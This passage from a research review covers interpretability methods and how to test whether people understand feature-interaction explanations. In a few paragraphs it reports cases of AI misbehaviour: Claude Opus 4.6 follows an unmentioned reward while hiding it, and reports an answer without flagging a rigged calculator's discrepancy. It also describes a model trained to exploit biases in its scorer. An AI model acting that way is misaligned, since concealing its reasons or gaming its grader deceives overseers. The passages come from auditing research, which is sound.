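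People can find convincing patterns where there are none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several kinds of method, including sparse autoencoders and causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to emotional pictures in a dead salmon. They recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. For supernodes, researchers could ask two analysts to group the nodes of the same graph independently, and include graphs from untrained networks to see whether the analysts find plausible explanations for those too.

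Some work from 2026 groups features or their roles automatically. The crosscoder study described earlier clustered features by how strongly they interacted. Tigges and colleagues cluster the small circuits around a neuron into "modes", so a neuron mostly related to Colorado can have a separate, rare mode for tornadoes. Automatic methods make the grouping repeatable, but a fixed set of clusters can't change with the prompt. For example, the three "Digital" features belong together when only the initial matters, but might need separating if the question were about capital letters.

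### From complete accounts to translations into text

By the end of 2026, the Anthropic team behind these graphs had changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but complete accounts have proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports better progress with translating models' internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main protection. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a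 similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn the activity at a single token and layer into a short text, and a second copy to rebuild the activity from that text alone. An explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural language autoencoders*. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

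Text has an advantage over a list of concepts because it can state how the concepts are related. Suppose a model has learned that even numbers earn a reward and odd numbers a penalty. A list containing "even", "odd", "reward" and "penalty" would be the same if the rule were reversed. The Jacobian lens has the same problem because it reads out a layer's concepts as individual tokens. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but its output is still a set of tokens.

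Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such statements are connected to what the model does. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a reward formula that favoured even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the translated text did. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, rebuilt the activity from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activity at one token. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and it worked better than a random change. Since the edit did not mention a particular answer, the text had probably captured something about how the model represented the rule.

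However, this edit replaced one concept with another. A stricter test of relations would keep all the words and only swap which kind of number is rewarded. In the paper's other tests, shuffling the bullet points or translating the text into French made little difference to the reconstruction. These tests do not settle the matter either, because both changes preserve each statement's meaning.

The translations also contain false details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model had read, broad themes were right more often than specific names or quotations. For example, a translation might be right that the passage concerns Korean historical records but include the name of a source that the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore give more weight to themes and to claims that recur across several tokens. Readers should probably be similarly cautious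 about claims that one concept affects another, since these are also fairly specific, although the checks did not measure errors in such claims.

In an auditing test, the translations helped an AI agent connect separate oddities in a model's behaviour. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to individual biases, while the translations often linked them to the idea of known scoring biases, a connection that a list of separate features can miss. But the translator started as a copy of the model being audited, so it had already learned about the biases. This makes it harder to know how much of the translations came from the model's activity rather than from what the translator had already learned.

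Researchers can use graphs to check some of these statements. In another case, researchers had Opus 4.6 use a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph then showed that both numbers influenced the reply and that the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer. The investigators used the translations to decide what to look for and the graph to compare the two influences.

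## Testing whether people understand the interactions

An explanation can correctly describe how a model's features interact and still leave people unable to predict what the model will do. To find out whether people understand the interactions, researchers have to ask them about cases where the interactions change the model's output.

### Choosing diagnostic cases

Suppose people see the SHAP explanation for the smoker with high body mass, which starts from 2 and adds 7 for smoking and 5 for high body mass. They then predict the cost for each kind of customer.

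| Customer | Answer from adding the scores | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, normal body mass | 2 | 2 |
| Non-smoker, high body mass | 7 | 3 |
| Smoker, normal body mass | 9 | 5 |
| Smoker, high body mass | 14 | 14 |

A reader who adds the scores and one who understands the interaction would give different answers only in the two middle rows. A different explanation would need different cases. If people saw the main effects of 3 and 1 instead, the two readers' answers would differ only in the last row. Researchers should therefore take the explanation that people will see and work out, for every question, the answer a reader would get by adding its scores.

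Researchers should also record which wrong answer people give. Someone who answers 9 for the smoker of normal body mass has probably added the scores, while someone who answers 12 has probably made a different mistake. A multiple-choice question should offer both 5 and 9.

Someone who distrusts high prices might also choose 5 by luck, without thinking about interactions, so the test needs control cases where adding is correct. One way is to invent a second insurer whose model is purely additive, 2 + 7*s* + 5*b*. This insurer also charges a smoker with high body mass 14, and the scores are again 7 and 5, but it charges a smoker of normal body mass 9 rather than 5. A reader who always picks the lower number will get this case wrong.

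Because the two insurers' explanations are identical, nobody who sees only the scores can know whether the answer is 5 or 9. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more generally that, for a broad class of scoring methods, models can share the same scores and still respond in arbitrarily different ways when an input changes. So if people who see only the scores get these questions wrong, their errors don't show that people find interactions hard, because the scores lack the information needed to answer. The test should offer "cannot tell" as an option, since that is the best answer for them.

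### Giving each group a comparable explanation

The experiment needs at least three groups, with people assigned at random. All groups see the same example customers and costs. The first group gets no explanation, the second gets additive scores, and the third gets scores and interactions.

The third group should see 3 for smoking, 1 for high body mass and 8 for having both. If researchers simply added the 8 to the second group's scores, a careful reader would calculate 2 + 7 + 5 + 8 = 22. But using 3 and 1 means the third group differs from the second in its single scores as well as in having an extra term. A fourth group that sees only the 3 and the 1 would show how much changing the single scores matters by itself.

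To test how the number of features in an interaction affects people's understanding, researchers can match two two-way interactions with one three-way interaction, as Halford and colleagues did with bar graphs. They could do this with, for example, an insurer's model that uses five yes-or-no features.

| | Version with pairs | Version with a triple |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | Smoking, high body mass, age, city | Smoking, high body mass, age, city, family history |
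| Combined effects | Smoking with high body mass; age with family history | Smoking with high body mass and age |
| Terms to read | 6 | 6 |
| Feature names to read | 8 | 8 |

Both versions also require the same arithmetic. For a customer with every feature except high body mass, the reader adds four numbers to the starting cost. If people do worse with the triple, the length of the explanation and the number of additions can't be the reason. A purely additive version can't match the other two in every respect, because each of its terms names only one feature.

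People could answer these questions by checking which terms apply and adding them up, without thinking about how the features work together. The test should therefore also include questions about effects, such as how much a particular customer would save by reaching a normal body mass. In the version with a triple, the answer depends on both smoking and age.

### What to measure, and how many people to ask

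Accuracy on the diagnostic cases is the main result, and accuracy on the controls shows whether people could do the task at all. Time matters because people may stay accurate by slowing down, as Lage and colleagues found with rules. Confidence shows whether people know they are missing something, and a reader who is sure the answer is 9 is in more danger than one who is guessing.

The questions should use new inputs, so that people can't simply repeat costs they have already seen. Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the explanation on the screen, because removing it tests memory as well as understanding. An underwriter who uses a model every day may need to remember how it works, but a customer reading a letter about a quote does not.

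Suppose 60 per cent of people answer a diagnostic question correctly with additive scores, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 75 per cent when they add interactions. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

people, or roughly 450 for three groups. This assumes one answer per person. Asking each person ten questions helps, but less than one might hope, because the same people tend to do well throughout. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, ten questions bring the number down to about 55 per group, not 15.

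A study needs a larger sample to show that the interactions help more on diagnostic cases than on controls. It would need about 300 people per group to detect a 15-point difference between the two gains if people's answers to the two kinds of question were unrelated, and fewer if the same people tend to do well on both.

### What simulation studies have found

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions of models' outputs from 32 undergraduates who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they made each prediction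 first without an explanation and then with one.

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists a few features with additive weights. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction. Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of changes that would flip the prediction. Composite combines all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. It groups the same predictions twice, by type of data and by type of test.

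| | Reviews | Personal details | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were wide, between 8 and 13 points either way, so some of the other methods may help too. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation highly.

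LIME, which had the largest gain, is additive. But the study did not sort its questions by whether features interacted, so it can't show whether LIME failed where interactions mattered. In one question, a film review changed from positive to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, so a reader who added them up would have expected the review to stay positive. But "devoid" could have a strong negative effect of its own, without any interaction, and an explanation of the original review doesn't cover words that were not in it. A test of interactions should change inputs only to values that the explanation covers.

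In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used models that judge whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake. People get only about 60 per cent of these judgements right, so they have few expectations of their own to confuse with the model's behaviour. The 173 participants guessed the model's verdict on a review, then edited the review to make the model less confident, and saw the effect of each edit. In the training rounds, but not the test rounds, some groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered.

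One of the models was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, so its score contains no interactions. Participants guessed its classification correctly 53.1 per cent of the time without seeing the weights and 54.5 per cent with them, where chance would give about 50. They had spent around 90 minutes on the task and tried about 225 versions of the reviews.

People did learn something about the other model, a neural network called BERT. One group saw lists of the words that most strongly suggested "genuine" or "fake", taken from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. In the test rounds, this group's edits cut BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for people without explanations. But they were no better at guessing BERT's verdicts (55.7 per cent correct, against 57.1). People can lower BERT's confidence if they know a few words that push it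 one way, but to predict its verdict they have to weigh everything in the review.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, also found that an explanation can help with one task and not another. They divided 236 people into four groups and showed them all an AI's house-price predictions. One group got no explanation, one got importance scores, one got a single example of a change that would alter the prediction, and one got a range of such changes. People who saw ranges estimated the true prices better than those with no explanation. Röber and colleagues count this as better understanding of the model, but the AI's prediction was on the screen when people made their estimates. When people had to predict the AI's output for new houses, the groups did not differ significantly.

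### Why interactions may not be to blame

Arora and colleagues found that people were no better at predicting a logistic regression, whose score has no interactions, than at predicting BERT. In the groups without explanations, people were slightly worse at predicting the logistic regression, but the two models gave different verdicts, so this is not a clean comparison. Participants had to remember the effects of many words, and that alone could explain their poor results. Testing only BERT might have led someone to blame interactions between words instead.

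A model with many features can be hard to understand even when the features don't interact. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people predicted the output of linear models that priced apartments using two or eight features. According to Arora and colleagues, participants could simulate the two-feature model but not the eight-feature one.

Some models with interactions are easier to follow than additive ones. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports how many of 930 people could work out the output of three kinds of model.

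| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for a given input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Output after a change to the input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both correct | 64% | 46% | 36% |

A decision tree can contain interactions, because a question on one branch may not appear on another. But to work out a single output, a person only has to follow one branch and make a few comparisons, while with a logistic regression they have to multiply and add.

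These results show that poor performance on a complicated model is weak evidence that interactions are hard to understand, unless people do better on an additive model with as many terms and as much arithmetic. The controls and matched versions described above are meant to provide that comparison. The results don't show that interactions are easy to understand.

### Language models as stand-in readers

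Recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human readers. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one human study of explanations with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though some models matched people more closely than others.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) extended this to 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. It compared how the models and people ranked the conditions, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). The average score was 0.65, and every model's overall average was positive.

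This result is weaker than it sounds, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three scores 0.5 or more half the time. The strongest of these results came from a study that taught people to judge blood alcohol levels. Eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, which a random order would do one time in six. People's scores differed little between the three conditions, at 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 per cent.

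None of the five studies compared explanations with and without interaction scores. They compared explanations such as feature importance, similar examples, suggested changes and reasons for recommending a film. One condition included decision rules, which can combine features, but it also showed importance scores, so the study could not isolate the effect of the combinations.

Kenny and colleagues also explain when a language model standing in for people will rank two conditions correctly. Its scores can be higher or lower than people's, as long as they are off by a similar amount in each condition. The ranking will match if the difference between the model's two errors is smaller than the difference between the two human scores.

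Interactions are likely to break this condition. Du and Sun's students got 84 per cent of three-way problems right and 72 per cent of four-way problems. A language model that got every problem right would score 16 points too high on the first kind and 28 points too high on the second, so its scores would not show the 12-point difference in difficulty. Something similar happened in Kenny and colleagues' task of classifying short biographies, where the models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers.

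A language model can refer back to every term in an explanation and write out a long calculation, whereas people start to lose track after a few related variables. A model may therefore handle an explanation with 50 interactions that no person could use. It can also fail where people would not. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that when small changes of wording greatly changed a question's meaning, the models' answers differed notably from people's, even for a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. They recommend checking models against human answers in every new use.

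Hong and Roth's June 2026 comparison of explanation types did not include interactions either. One type listed important sentences and important words together but did not show how they combine. It raised the machine reader's accuracy by 8 to 9 points, less than listing the sentences alone did.

Hong and Roth also used a smaller model trained on the explanations as a second kind of machine reader. When the explanation was the reasoning of the model being explained, results from the two kinds of reader largely agreed on how much it helped. When the explanation listed sentences or words, agreement was weak or even negative, so at least one kind of reader must be a poor predictor of how people would do with such explanations.

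The comparison that comes closest to testing interactions is by Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. It covers three kinds of explanation for models that compare two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it:

- single words;
- pairs of words, one from each text;
- pairs of phrases, one from each text.

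*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives the example of linking "the most populous county in the USA" in one text with "Los Angeles County" in the other.

Sun and colleagues trained BERT and BART models to predict the original model's answers using each kind of explanation, with the same number of distinct words in each. Pairs of phrases helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points on a 100-point accuracy measure.

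This doesn't show that the pairing itself helped. Phrases are easier to understand than scattered words, and the study had no condition with unpaired phrases. The phrases also included words that mattered little to the original model, which suggests that some of the benefit came from context.

Sun and colleagues also estimated how easy the explanations would be for people to understand by measuring how evenly the importance is spread over the items. Under this measure, scores of 3, 1 and 8 for three separate features are as complex as scores of 3 for smoking, 1 for high body mass and 8 for the two together. The measure therefore doesn't account for the extra difficulty of understanding an interaction.

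Machine readers are more useful for preparing an experiment than for replacing it. If a capable language model sees the scores and interactions and still can't work out the 5, the explanation probably lacks something or the question is unclear. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses language models to find problems with a study's questions before people answer them. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses simulated readers to predict which properties of an explanation matter for which task, then checks the predictions with people who diagnose imaginary aliens.

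### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary the order of the interactions in an explanation of a trained model and test whether people can predict the model's output. In 2021, Tsang and colleagues called for more advanced user studies of interaction explanations, but each study since then has left out part of this design.

Halford and colleagues varied the order of the interactions, but used invented graphs instead of a model. Lage and colleagues asked people for predictions, but varied the number of combinations in handwritten rules. Hegselmann and colleagues showed doctors pairwise maps from a trained model, but didn't ask them to predict its output. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for ordinary users, only a few participants could correctly read a heat map of two interacting features. This suggests the doctors' results may not carry over to the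 public, but the study didn't compare pairs with triples. *Fiper* (2024) gave 15 people rules with increasing numbers of conditions, but asked them which features were in the rule and which mattered most.

*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) comes closest to testing this. It explained a random forest that predicts house prices from the number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age. One explanation used the same price per bathroom for every house. Another used $16,000 per bathroom for houses under 2,500 square feet and $57,000 for larger ones, an interaction between bathrooms and living area. A third gave one set of prices for typical houses and listed only the changes for large ones.

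In interviews with 14 students, most preferred explanations in which the price of a feature could vary. One said it was "not very realistic" for a bathroom always to be worth the same. This is encouraging, since the students found interactions natural when they matched what they already believed about houses. But it is evidence of preference rather than understanding, and people might find an equally simple interaction much harder if it went against their expectations.

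Bo and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on how quickly people used the explanations, how well they remembered them and how well they understood the AI. Its design can't isolate the effect of interactions, because the explanations differed in other ways. The explanation with two full sets of prices had ten numbers to learn, while the one with a single set had five. It also matched the model more closely, with an average error of $48,500 compared with $68,400. People might predict better with the longer explanation because it is more accurate, or worse because there is more to learn, whether or not they understand the interaction.

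Researchers could still use the same house-price task to run the missing test. They could write two explanations with the same number of terms, one where the value of a bathroom depends on living area and another where it depends on living area and grade together. To keep accuracy equal too, they would train a separate model to follow each explanation exactly. They could then repeat the test with the feature names hidden to see how much people had relied on what they already knew about houses.
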